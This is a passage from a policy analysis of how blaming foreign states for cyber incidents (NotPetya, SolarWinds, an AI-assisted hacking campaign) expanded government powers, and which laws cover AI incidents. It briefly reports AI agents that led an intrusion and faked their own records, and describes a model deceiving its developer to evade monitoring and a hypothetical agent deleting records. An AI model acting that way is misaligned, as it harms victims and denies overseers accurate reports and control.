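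Because Anthropic runs the model, it could see the accounts, the prompts and the commands that Claude issued. These records are good evidence that people were directing Claude, and the choice of targets may suggest what those people wanted. The records are much weaker evidence of who employed the hackers, which was also the hardest question about Lin's hacker George. Anthropic may have had other evidence, but it did not explain in its report what connected the hackers to the Chinese government.

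BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that many researchers were skeptical. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders could search for in their own records. It also hadn't named the victims, so outsiders couldn't ask them for matching evidence. Mandiant, by contrast, released more than 3,000 indicators with its 2013 report on the Chinese army.

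There are reasons to publish less. Attackers can learn from detailed evidence what gave them away, and victims may not want publicity. The hackers also relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. These reasons better explain why Anthropic left out the indicators than why it left out an argument for Chinese state involvement. Anthropic said that it had worked with the authorities, who may have been able to check its conclusion, but the public could not.

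The attribution may be correct, but a private company accused a foreign government using records that it alone controlled, and it did not have to meet any legal standard of proof.

### What the law can make developers reveal

In both cases the developer chose what to publish. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock |
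| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | Under the code, the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

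A reporting deadline is of little use if the law doesn't cover the incident. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A California Assembly committee's analysis puts catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in with no injuries and limited damage could therefore qualify only as deception, and another law firm, Goodwin (2025), notes that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk."

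On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, METR published the best public evidence of deception, its findings about agents faking their own records. That evidence might not have changed the state's answer, because SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. But ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies.

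A report under SB 53 would also contain little information. The law, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers do not have to attach logs, prompts or reasoning traces. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state can share them with the federal government. From 2027 the public will get an anonymized annual summary.

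New York's law sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for their contents. The final version also adopted some of California's key definitions (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it may leave similar gaps. Developers that redact parts of their published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That duty covers documents about safety practices, but incident investigators would mainly want the agents' logs.

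All three deadlines depend on what the developer knows. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A 72-hour deadline would probably have run from then until July 23, two days after OpenAI's own disclosure. New York's "reasonable belief" test could start the clock earlier if a regulator argued that the warnings in May, June or early July were enough. Otherwise, a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

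The EU can ask for much more. Its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, calls for an account of the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand documents and examine models, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on August 2, 2026, after the intrusion. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, so it could argue that the Act did not apply to that model. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

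The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. State attorneys general and congressional committees can seek records after an incident, but Mission Local reported that members of Congress had had little success getting key records from OpenAI. Federal guidance on responding to AI incidents is at an early stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May 2026 presentation from the US standards agency NIST, proposes one category for attacks on AI systems, including hidden instructions, and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST plans separate guidance for each, so responders would need a working guess about the cause to know which guidance to follow.

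## What did blaming Russia's military for NotPetya change?

In February 2018, the White House joined five other governments in blaming Russia for NotPetya, malware that had wrecked computers around the world the previous summer. It published no evidence for the accusation. By that September, US Cyber Command had much more freedom to break into foreign networks, but the dates and the reasons lawmakers gave point mostly to causes other than the accusation.

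### The attack and the accusation

On June 27, 2017, hackers spread NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like the work of criminals using ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. But Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* reports that NotPetya's designers had made the files impossible to recover even if the victim paid. This suggested that the attack was sabotage.

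The malware moved through networks by stealing login credentials and exploiting a Microsoft software flaw that a leak of National Security Agency tools had made public. It reached about 200,000 computers, according to *Cyber Week in Review* (Segal, 2018). The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but the Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. The Heritage Valley hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

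Ukraine's security service blamed Russia in July 2017. The UK and the US followed on February 15, 2018, seven and a half months after the attack, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark joined them. DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018) reports that Russia called the accusation baseless.

In *Australian Government attribution of the ‘NotPetya’ cyber incident to Russia*, Taylor (2018) said Australia based its judgment partly on consultation with the US and the UK, so the six findings were not independent. Australia blamed "Russian state sponsored actors," while the US and the UK specifically blamed the Russian military.

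Of these governments, only the US promised "international consequences." When a reporter asked what they would be, an official answered, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive, *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*). A month later, the Treasury Department sanctioned five Russian organizations and 19 people, citing NotPetya and interference in the 2016 election among its reasons.

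Prosecutors took much longer, and it was October 2020 when a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists the allegations against each man, including that four of them developed parts of NotPetya. The indictment named the people who allegedly carried out the attack, which the White House had not done. It is still an accusation, and a US court can't test it unless one of the officers leaves Russia or Russia hands him over.

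So the government's public responses to NotPetya itself came from the Treasury and Justice Departments, although the culprit was a foreign military.

### What the military gained in 2018

Cyber Command could already attack foreign networks if the president told it to, but getting permission was difficult. A 2011 law quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2018) affirmed that the Defense Department could conduct offensive operations in cyberspace "upon direction by the President."

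A 2012 order from President Obama required presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences." Definitions published by the National Security Archive count serious harm to US foreign policy as one such consequence, so the risk of a diplomatic dispute could be enough to require presidential approval.

The military also faced a dispute about covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government intends to deny. US law requires the president to approve covert action in writing and to tell the congressional intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but officials outside the Pentagon apparently argued that hacking outside a war zone was too new to be traditional. As a result, outside war zones the Pentagon could propose only operations it was willing to conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States.

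Four changes in 2018 removed most of these obstacles. Two were sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets military policy.

| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1632 | Other agencies could object that secret hacking outside a war zone was covert action | Such hacking counts as traditional military activity, and the president or the defense secretary can approve it |
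| Section 1642 | No law specifically authorized Cyber Command to act against another country's hacking campaign | Cyber Command may "disrupt, defeat, and deter" campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) | Many operations needed a long review by several agencies | The president can delegate decisions to the defense secretary, and operations below a "use of force" can go ahead faster |
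| The "defend forward" strategy | Cyber Command mainly defended military networks and responded to attacks | Cyber Command works continuously in foreign networks, close to where attacks begin |

Section 1642 requires an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the US government or people, and one of the four named countries must be responsible for it. The president and the defense secretary, or their authorized deputies, decide whether both conditions are met. Attribution is therefore a legal requirement for using this power. The same campaign by a criminal gang with no link to those governments would not qualify.

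This was less new authority than it may appear. *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018) describes section 1632 as a way to defeat objections, not as a new grant of power. Section 1642 may also be legally unnecessary, because successive administrations have claimed that the president can order limited military action without congressional approval. On that view, few cyber operations would need a vote, since they rarely put American troops in danger.

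In practice, this took influence away from other institutions. The CIA normally carries out covert action, and the State Department often gets a say in whether it goes ahead. Once deniable hacking counted as ordinary military activity, the Pentagon no longer had to follow the covert action process. Congressional oversight shifted too, because covert action is reported to the intelligence committees, while military cyber operations are reported to the armed services committees, as Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*. The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours of an operation meant to have effects abroad outside a war zone.

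Congress had less influence over NSPM-13, which the president issued alone. The administration took more than 17 months to give lawmakers the documents they needed for oversight, according to Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*.

General Paul Nakasone, who took over Cyber Command in 2018, later summarized the strategy by saying that defending military networks "requires executing operations outside our military networks" (quoted in FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020)). Around the November 2018 elections, his command disrupted the network of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda to Americans online. The command also messaged individual Russian hackers to show that it knew who they were. In 2019 it disrupted Iranian systems after Iran shot down a US drone. The strategy did not stop Russian spies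 from getting into US agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020.

All of these gains concerned operations abroad. The Senate had also wanted to explicitly authorize Cyber Command to watch people working for Russia on foreign networks, and to have the Pentagon use the results to help social media companies find those people's accounts. The final law dropped the explicit authorization of surveillance. Sections 1632 and 1642 gave the military no say over what American software companies could build or sell. Even if the NotPetya attribution had caused every one of these changes, it would be a poor precedent for a military takeover of AI developers, though a better one for the military gaining permission to disrupt a foreign AI system.

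### Did the attribution cause the change?

The order of events makes a large effect unlikely.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2011 | Congress first tries to settle whether secret military hacking is covert action |
| 2016 | Russia interferes in the US election; in December, Congress requires Cyber Command's elevation to a full combatant command |
| June 2017 | NotPetya spreads |
| August 2017 | President Trump announces Cyber Command's elevation |
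| February 2018 | The US and its allies blame Russia for NotPetya |
| Early 2018 | Cyber Command publishes its new strategy |
| May 2018 | The elevation takes effect |
| June 2018 | A Senate committee reports on its version of the new cyber powers |
| August 2018 | The defense act becomes law, and Trump issues NSPM-13 |

The attribution can't have caused Cyber Command's rise in rank, because Congress had required it before NotPetya existed. The new strategy came out so soon after the White House statement that work on it had probably already begun. The attribution could have influenced the defense act and NSPM-13, which both came later.

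The House and Senate negotiators don't mention NotPetya in their explanation of section 1642, in the conference report from U.S. Congress (2018). If blaming Russia's military for the attack led to the provision, lawmakers had good reason to say so, since the White House had just called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The negotiators' example is "Russia's information operations against the United States and European allies," and they complain of the administration's "passivity" in response. In its earlier committee report, the U.S. Senate justifies its version of the provision by describing Russian influence operations inside the United States.

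Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, also left NotPetya out of his speech about the finished bill. "Russia attacked the heart of our democracy in 2016," he said, and he warned of more attacks on the 2018 midterm elections, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018). The Washington Times (2018) gave the same explanation, reporting that lawmakers from both parties wanted to use the military budget to address election meddling.

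The wording of section 1642 also fits election interference better than it fits NotPetya. It mentions attempts to influence American elections, and it requires an ongoing campaign against the United States. NotPetya was a single attack on Ukraine that got out of control. Lawyers could have argued that it belonged to a wider Russian campaign, but a law written in response to NotPetya would probably have mentioned attacks on other countries that spread to American companies.

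Section 1632 had even less to do with any particular culprit. Congress had tried to settle the covert action dispute in 2011, but its wording was too vague. The 2018 negotiators blamed the executive branch for "squandered years" on the question. Section 1632 looks like one of Warnement's "prepackaged solutions."

John Bolton's appointment as national security adviser in April 2018 may explain the timing of NSPM-13 better than the attribution does. Many military hackers thought Obama's order was needlessly restrictive, and some officials had wanted to replace it for years. Bolton led a new push to do so when he took office, according to The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools*.

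There are still reasons to think NotPetya had some influence. The Senate committee held closed hearings as well as open ones, and members may have discussed it there. The negotiators said they were disappointed with past responses to "adversary cyberattacks" in general, which could include NotPetya. Anatoliy Kovalev, one of the officers charged in 2020 over NotPetya, already faced charges over hacking connected to the 2016 election. An official who blamed the GRU for both would have had a stronger case for retaliating, but the published record isn't enough to tell how much each attack contributed.

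My reading of this would be too narrow if it treated NotPetya as the only attribution that mattered.

Section 1642 does look like a response to blame, because it came after US intelligence agencies had publicly held Russia responsible for interfering in the 2016 election. The original Senate provision would have let the military use the new power only against Russia. Negotiators then added China, North Korea and Iran, citing the "significant cyber threats" they posed but no particular incident.

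In the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), congressional negotiators also urged the president to consider whether a fast response should sometimes take priority over "full technical attribution," which means establishing who was responsible. Such a policy would let the military act on a suspicion, and any correction might come too late to matter.

### Who paid for the damage

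The attribution had a clearer effect on insurance. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya under its property policies, and the food company Mondelez claimed about $100 million from the insurer Zurich. Both companies' policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The exclusion would not have applied if criminals had written NotPetya. Zurich cited it to reject Mondelez's claim in June 2018, less than four months after the White House blamed the Russian military.

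Merck won in court. In December 2021 a New Jersey trial judge ruled that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare, and noted that insurers had kept the old wording even though they knew states were carrying out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian company's accounting software, even one by a government, so the insurers would have lost even if they had proved that Russia was responsible.

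These rulings set a limited precedent. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before New Jersey's Supreme Court could hear the case. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in 2022 without a ruling on the exclusion. A court in another state, or one reading a different policy, could decide differently.

Insurers had already started to change their policies. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, published model exclusions for cyber policies. The main test of whether a state was responsible was whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. The insurer did not have to pay while the government's decision was pending. If the government took unreasonably long or named nobody, the insurer had to prove state involvement with other evidence.

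In August 2022 Lloyd's went further and told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023. The exclusion must cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Policies must also explain how the insurer and policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible. The Lloyd's Market Association revised its model wording in 2023. One set of clauses now treats official attribution as possible evidence, and another doesn't mention attribution.

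Under the 2021 wording, a company in Merck's position might have waited seven and a half months for the US government to name a culprit, and the announcement might then have helped its insurer deny the claim. The company could still have been paid, because the exclusions also depend on how badly the attack damaged a country, and some versions cover computers outside that country. But a statement officials made for diplomatic reasons could have cost the victim hundreds of millions of dollars.

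The same could happen after an AI incident. A victim whose policy excludes state-backed attacks would benefit if investigators blamed a criminal or a malfunctioning model, while its insurer would benefit if they blamed a foreign government. If the policy accepts any reasonable evidence, the insurer might not need to wait for an official statement. It could cite a report from the AI developer, such as Anthropic's report blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group. The victim would have trouble challenging that report without the developer's records.

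## What did blaming Russian spies for SolarWinds change?

In April 2021, the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for breaking into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Three years earlier, it had blamed Russia's military for NotPetya. This time the new powers went to civilian agencies, mainly CISA. But most of CISA's gains were under way before the government named the SVR, and by 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff.

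### The break-in and the accusation

In December 2020 the security company FireEye was investigating the theft of its own hacking tools when it found malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program for managing computer networks. The update exposed about 18,000 customers, but the intruders went further into only a small share of their networks. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported in February that the intruders had gained access to files and email at nine or more federal agencies and about 100 companies.

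Within about a day of FireEye's announcement, and before the government had named a suspect, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion products.

In their first finding about the culprit, published on January 5, 2021, four agencies said they thought the hackers were "likely Russian in origin" and were gathering intelligence (CISA, *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, 2021). This contradicted the president they worked for, Donald Trump, who had suggested that China might be responsible (Sebenius, *Intelligence officials blame Russia for major hack that targeted U.S. government*, 2021).

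The statement also described each agency's role in the response. The FBI led the investigation, CISA led the work of helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinated the intelligence. The National Security Agency had only a supporting role. A 2016 presidential directive had already assigned the three lead roles for any significant cyber incident, whoever was behind it, so CISA's role didn't depend on the finding about Russia.

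On April 15, 2021, the Biden administration blamed the SVR, a Russian intelligence service, for the hack, about four months after FireEye discovered it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) reported that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this attribution. Britain agreed, but the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*.

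The United States expelled ten Russian officials and sanctioned six Russian technology companies. It also barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. These measures were a response to both the hack and Russian interference in the 2020 election. Officials said parts of the response would "remain unseen," so the military or the intelligence agencies may have acted in secret.

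### What civilian agencies gained

| Gain | Signs of it before April 15, 2021 | Formal step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA can hunt for intruders on federal networks without permission | In the House defense bill in 2020 | Became law on January 1, 2021 |
| $650 million for CISA | Biden asked for $690 million in January | Became law on March 11, 2021 |
| New sanctions powers for the Treasury | Officials promised a response to the hackers in March | Order signed on April 15, 2021 |
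| Executive Order 14028 on software security | Officials described the plans in March | Order signed on May 12, 2021 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No public sign in the March briefing | Created by Order 14028; first members in February 2022 |

CISA's new power to hunt for threats had the least to do with Russia. The agency previously needed another agency's agreement to search that agency's systems. The new law lets it look for threats "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies," according to the text on GovInfo. The power covers federal systems, not private ones.

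The provision came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend cyber policy. Testimony by its leaders to the Senate Armed Services Committee shows that the House had included the power in its defense bill but the Senate had not. On December 8, the think tank FDD (2020) described a "raft" of provisions to strengthen CISA, and both chambers had passed the final bill by December 11, two days before FireEye announced what it had found.

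The hack probably made little difference to whether the bill became law, because Congress had already passed it with enough votes to override a veto when the news broke. Trump vetoed it on December 23 for unrelated reasons, and Congress completed its override on January 1, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. Nextgov's *CISA Shares Specs for Threat-Hunting Solution* (2021) reported that lawmakers used the hack to argue for the hunting provisions.

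CISA also benefited from a longer trend. Third Way's *The Militarization of Cyberspace* found that, a year earlier, the annual defense acts had started to include more civilian cyber provisions. The commission's recommendations made up 26% of the cyber provisions in the act that gave CISA its hunting power.

Biden cited the recent breaches when he asked for the money, so it was a response to the hack. But Russia's involvement may not have been a reason for it, because the same defenses would have been useful against Chinese spies or a criminal gang.

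Order 14028 was also being planned before the government named the SVR. In March, a month earlier, an official told reporters to expect executive action on software security within weeks. The official compared it to restaurant hygiene grades, which show customers how clean a kitchen is. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration’s Response* (2021) also records that the administration was not seeking new powers to monitor American networks "at this time," partly because of civil liberties.

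When the government named the SVR, another official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021) that defense had two parts, "them and us." "Them" meant Russia, which led to sanctions and expulsions. "Us" meant badly secured software and agencies that couldn't see what was happening on their own networks, which led to the order. In Stone's terms, the administration told a story of intention and a story of carelessness about the same incident, and each gave work to different institutions.

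Biden signed the order five days after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which may have affected the timing. The order told agencies to encrypt their data, require more than a password to log in, and keep better logs. It also called for security standards for software the government buys. Companies and governments elsewhere buy the same products, so officials hoped federal spending would improve them for everyone.

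The response to SolarWinds gave civilian officials some influence over how American companies build software, influence the military had not gained in 2018. SolarWinds is therefore a closer precedent than NotPetya for government control over AI developers. The control was limited, though, because companies that didn't sell to the government could ignore the standards.

The Treasury's new powers depended much more than CISA's on blaming Russia. Biden's sanctions order targeted harmful acts by the Russian government, and officials said it contained powers they were not yet using. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Treasury based many of its sanctions on this order. If investigators had blamed a criminal gang, CISA could still have received its money and its hunting power, but the president would have had less reason to target Russia's debt.

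### Why Russia led to CISA this time

One possible reason is that NotPetya destroyed data, while the SVR mostly stole it. The United States spies on other governments too, and a reporter asked officials why this operation deserved punishment. They cited the scale of the breach, how quickly a spy inside a network can start to disrupt it, and the cost to private victims.

The difference may explain why the public response did not include military action, but it is less useful for explaining which institution gained power. The lawmakers who expanded Cyber Command's authority in 2018 were mainly worried about Russian election interference, which had not wrecked computers either. Even if the military lacked a reason to retaliate, that wouldn't explain why CISA should be able to search other agencies' networks.

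The identity of the victims explains more than the blame on Russia does. NotPetya's best-known victims were Ukrainian organizations and private companies, so the US government had no networks of its own to repair. The SolarWinds attack compromised at least nine US agencies. The president can give orders to agencies and decide what software they buy, and CISA was already responsible for helping to defend them. CISA gained the right to search the agencies' networks, but not those of the about 100 companies that were also victims.

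A second hack, in early 2021, offers a rough comparison. Attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program that many private organizations ran on their own servers. The suspects were linked to the Chinese government. Officials set up a coordinating group like the one for SolarWinds and invited private companies to join it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by Congress's watchdog, describes emergency directives to agencies and cooperation with industry in response to the two hacks. So the government used much the same civilian measures when the suspects were linked to a different country, and it relied on cooperation where the victims were private.

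The change of administration also mattered for some of the gains. Biden chose to issue the software order and create the review board, and Trump might have done neither if he had won in 2020. But before Biden took office, Congress had already granted the hunting power and the four agencies had divided up the SolarWinds response.

Another, simpler reason the military gained nothing new is that Congress and Trump had already given Cyber Command most of what it wanted in 2018. It could have used those powers against the SVR without asking for more, and any such operation might still be secret. Counting the powers granted after SolarWinds therefore shows which institutions gained authority, but it could miss one that responded with powers it already had.

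### The attempt to blame the company

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC accused the company of misleading investors about how good its security was. It didn't dispute that foreign spies had broken in.

Part of the case could have given the SEC a lot more power. US law requires public companies to have internal accounting controls, and the SEC argued that weak cybersecurity could violate this requirement. If the courts had agreed, the SEC could have policed the cybersecurity of any company listed on a US stock exchange.

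In July 2024 a federal judge rejected that argument and most of the others. Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, explain that the judge read accounting controls as covering financial transactions, not flaws in source code. The judge also thought the SEC was criticizing in hindsight what SolarWinds had told investors in the first days after the discovery. Only claims about a security statement on the company's website survived.

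The case weakened in 2025, when the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had carried out several of the practices described in the statement, such as enforcing password complexity. The two sides reached a tentative settlement in July but did not finalize it. On November 20 the SEC permanently dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion," according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

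Tannenbaum and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, connect the dismissal to the new administration's narrower priorities. That may explain why the SEC gave up the remaining claims, but the judge had thrown out the most ambitious parts of the case while Biden was still president. The SEC did gain some oversight independently of the case, through rules that since December 2023 have required public companies to disclose serious cyber incidents promptly.

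### What was left by 2026

The review board lost its members first. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds breach, but it started with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package, and never reviewed SolarWinds. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in 2024 it concluded that a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed Chinese-linked hackers to read senior officials' email.

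In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board was still empty in November 2026. The Department of Homeland Security described the dismissals as a way to save money, and a leading Republican in the House had separately complained that the board had no safeguards against conflicts of interest.

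CISA kept its legal powers but lost staff. More than 1,000 people had left by November 2026, and the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). The administration had also proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces the cuts at CISA to Trump's anger at Chris Krebs, the agency's former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reports that the White House also resented the agency's role in what it saw as the suppression of conservative opinions. The cuts did not result from anyone changing their mind about the SVR.

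CISA may regain some of its staff. It planned to hire more than 300 people, and about 250 candidates were waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A permanent director may take longer. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, in November, but a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to hold up the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

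The gains lasted longer when Congress had written them into law. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the US Code, still listed the hunting power in December 2025. Repealing it would take another act of Congress, whereas the administration could empty the board on its own. The rules on buying software were also easy to weaken. Under Biden, the White House budget office had told agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers that they followed secure practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026.

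But an agency may not have enough staff to use the powers a law gives it. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers asked GAO in August 2026 to find out how the cuts had affected CISA's work. Until someone answers that question, we can't tell how much of its hunting power CISA still uses.

The sanctions order was not an act of Congress either, but it became more useful after 2021 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the Treasury new reasons to use it. Authority gained after someone is blamed for an incident seems to last if people in power still want to use it, even if they no longer care about the incident.

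Some lawmakers want to rebuild the review board and have it investigate AI. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power that would examine AI-driven hacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. If Congress doesn't pass the bills by January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

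CISA already has a formal role in overseeing frontier AI. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, a 2026 executive order made CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. CISA may have less influence than the other two because it has a much smaller staff and no confirmed director. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new group on AI and cybersecurity. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies.

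## Which legal powers over AI does a foreign-threat finding open?

President Biden's 2021 sanctions order against Russia relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents can use only against threats from abroad. They must first make a foreign-threat finding, an official determination that such a threat exists. This seems to give any president who wants more control over AI a reason to prefer a foreign culprit for an AI incident.

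The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 without having blamed a foreign state for any attack. It used export controls, which require a license before technology goes abroad or reaches foreign nationals.

### Emergency powers, step by step

Suppose investigators conclude that a foreign intelligence service tricked the shipping company's AI agent into deleting the port's booking records. The president could then use IEEPA in four steps:

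1. Find that there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy, and that its source is wholly or substantially abroad.
2. Declare a national emergency over that threat and report it to Congress, which doesn't have to approve.
3. Block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. For example, the Treasury could freeze the accounts of the spies' front company and forbid Americans to deal with it.
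4. Renew the emergency every year, or it lapses.

The act sets no standard of proof for the finding, and the culprit doesn't have to be a state. A foreign extortion gang would be enough. But if the agent deleted the bookings on its own to clear a backlog, and the developer and the shipping company were both American, the president would have no foreign source to cite.

Freezing property doesn't change who owns it. To confiscate it, the president must meet a stricter test, which Congress added after September 11. The United States must be in armed hostilities, or a foreign country or foreign nationals must have attacked it, and the president must determine that the property's owner took part in or supported the hostilities or attack. Like Cyber Command's power to disrupt campaigns by four named countries, the power to confiscate depends on attribution.

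Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Since 1985 Congress has had to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. If a president declared an emergency over an AI incident and the attribution turned out to be wrong, Congress would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to end the emergency.

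### What presidents have done with the act

In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, which let the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers and their helpers. The Treasury has used this power against criminals as well as governments, including the Russian cybercrime group Evil Corp in 2019. In 2025 President Trump limited these sanctions to foreign persons.

Presidents have also used IEEPA to control American companies' dealings with foreigners. Under a 2019 order, the Commerce Department can forbid deals involving technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. A 2021 order required the department to make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. In 2024 the department proposed rules that would also have made those companies report when foreign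 customers, but not American ones, were training powerful AI models.

An August 2026 order on the electrical grid similarly lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities that officials consider national security risks, according to Willrich (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*.

IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials," such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020, federal judges blocked parts of Trump's ban on TikTok partly because the app's users were sharing such materials. An AI developer could argue that the text its model writes for foreign customers deserves the same protection. The argument is weaker for model weights, which work more like software. The exemption also does not cover some exports that the government controls under other laws.

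The Supreme Court limited the act further in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six of nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. They did not decide whether the foreign threats Trump had cited were real. So even an unchallenged foreign-threat finding gives a president only the powers in the act. These clearly include freezing foreign assets. The act does not list licensing American AI models, and a president who claimed that power would face much the same objection as Trump did over tariffs.

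### Export controls need no emergency

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports without an emergency or an incident. The department can require a license because of what an item is, who will receive it, or what they will use it for. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces the "catch-all" controls on use to the early 1990s and says they can cover widely available items.

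The department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have regularly used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that the government does not publish them. A letter takes effect immediately, with no period for public comment.

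An export can happen inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign employee who is not a permanent resident, the law treats the release as an export to the employee's home country.

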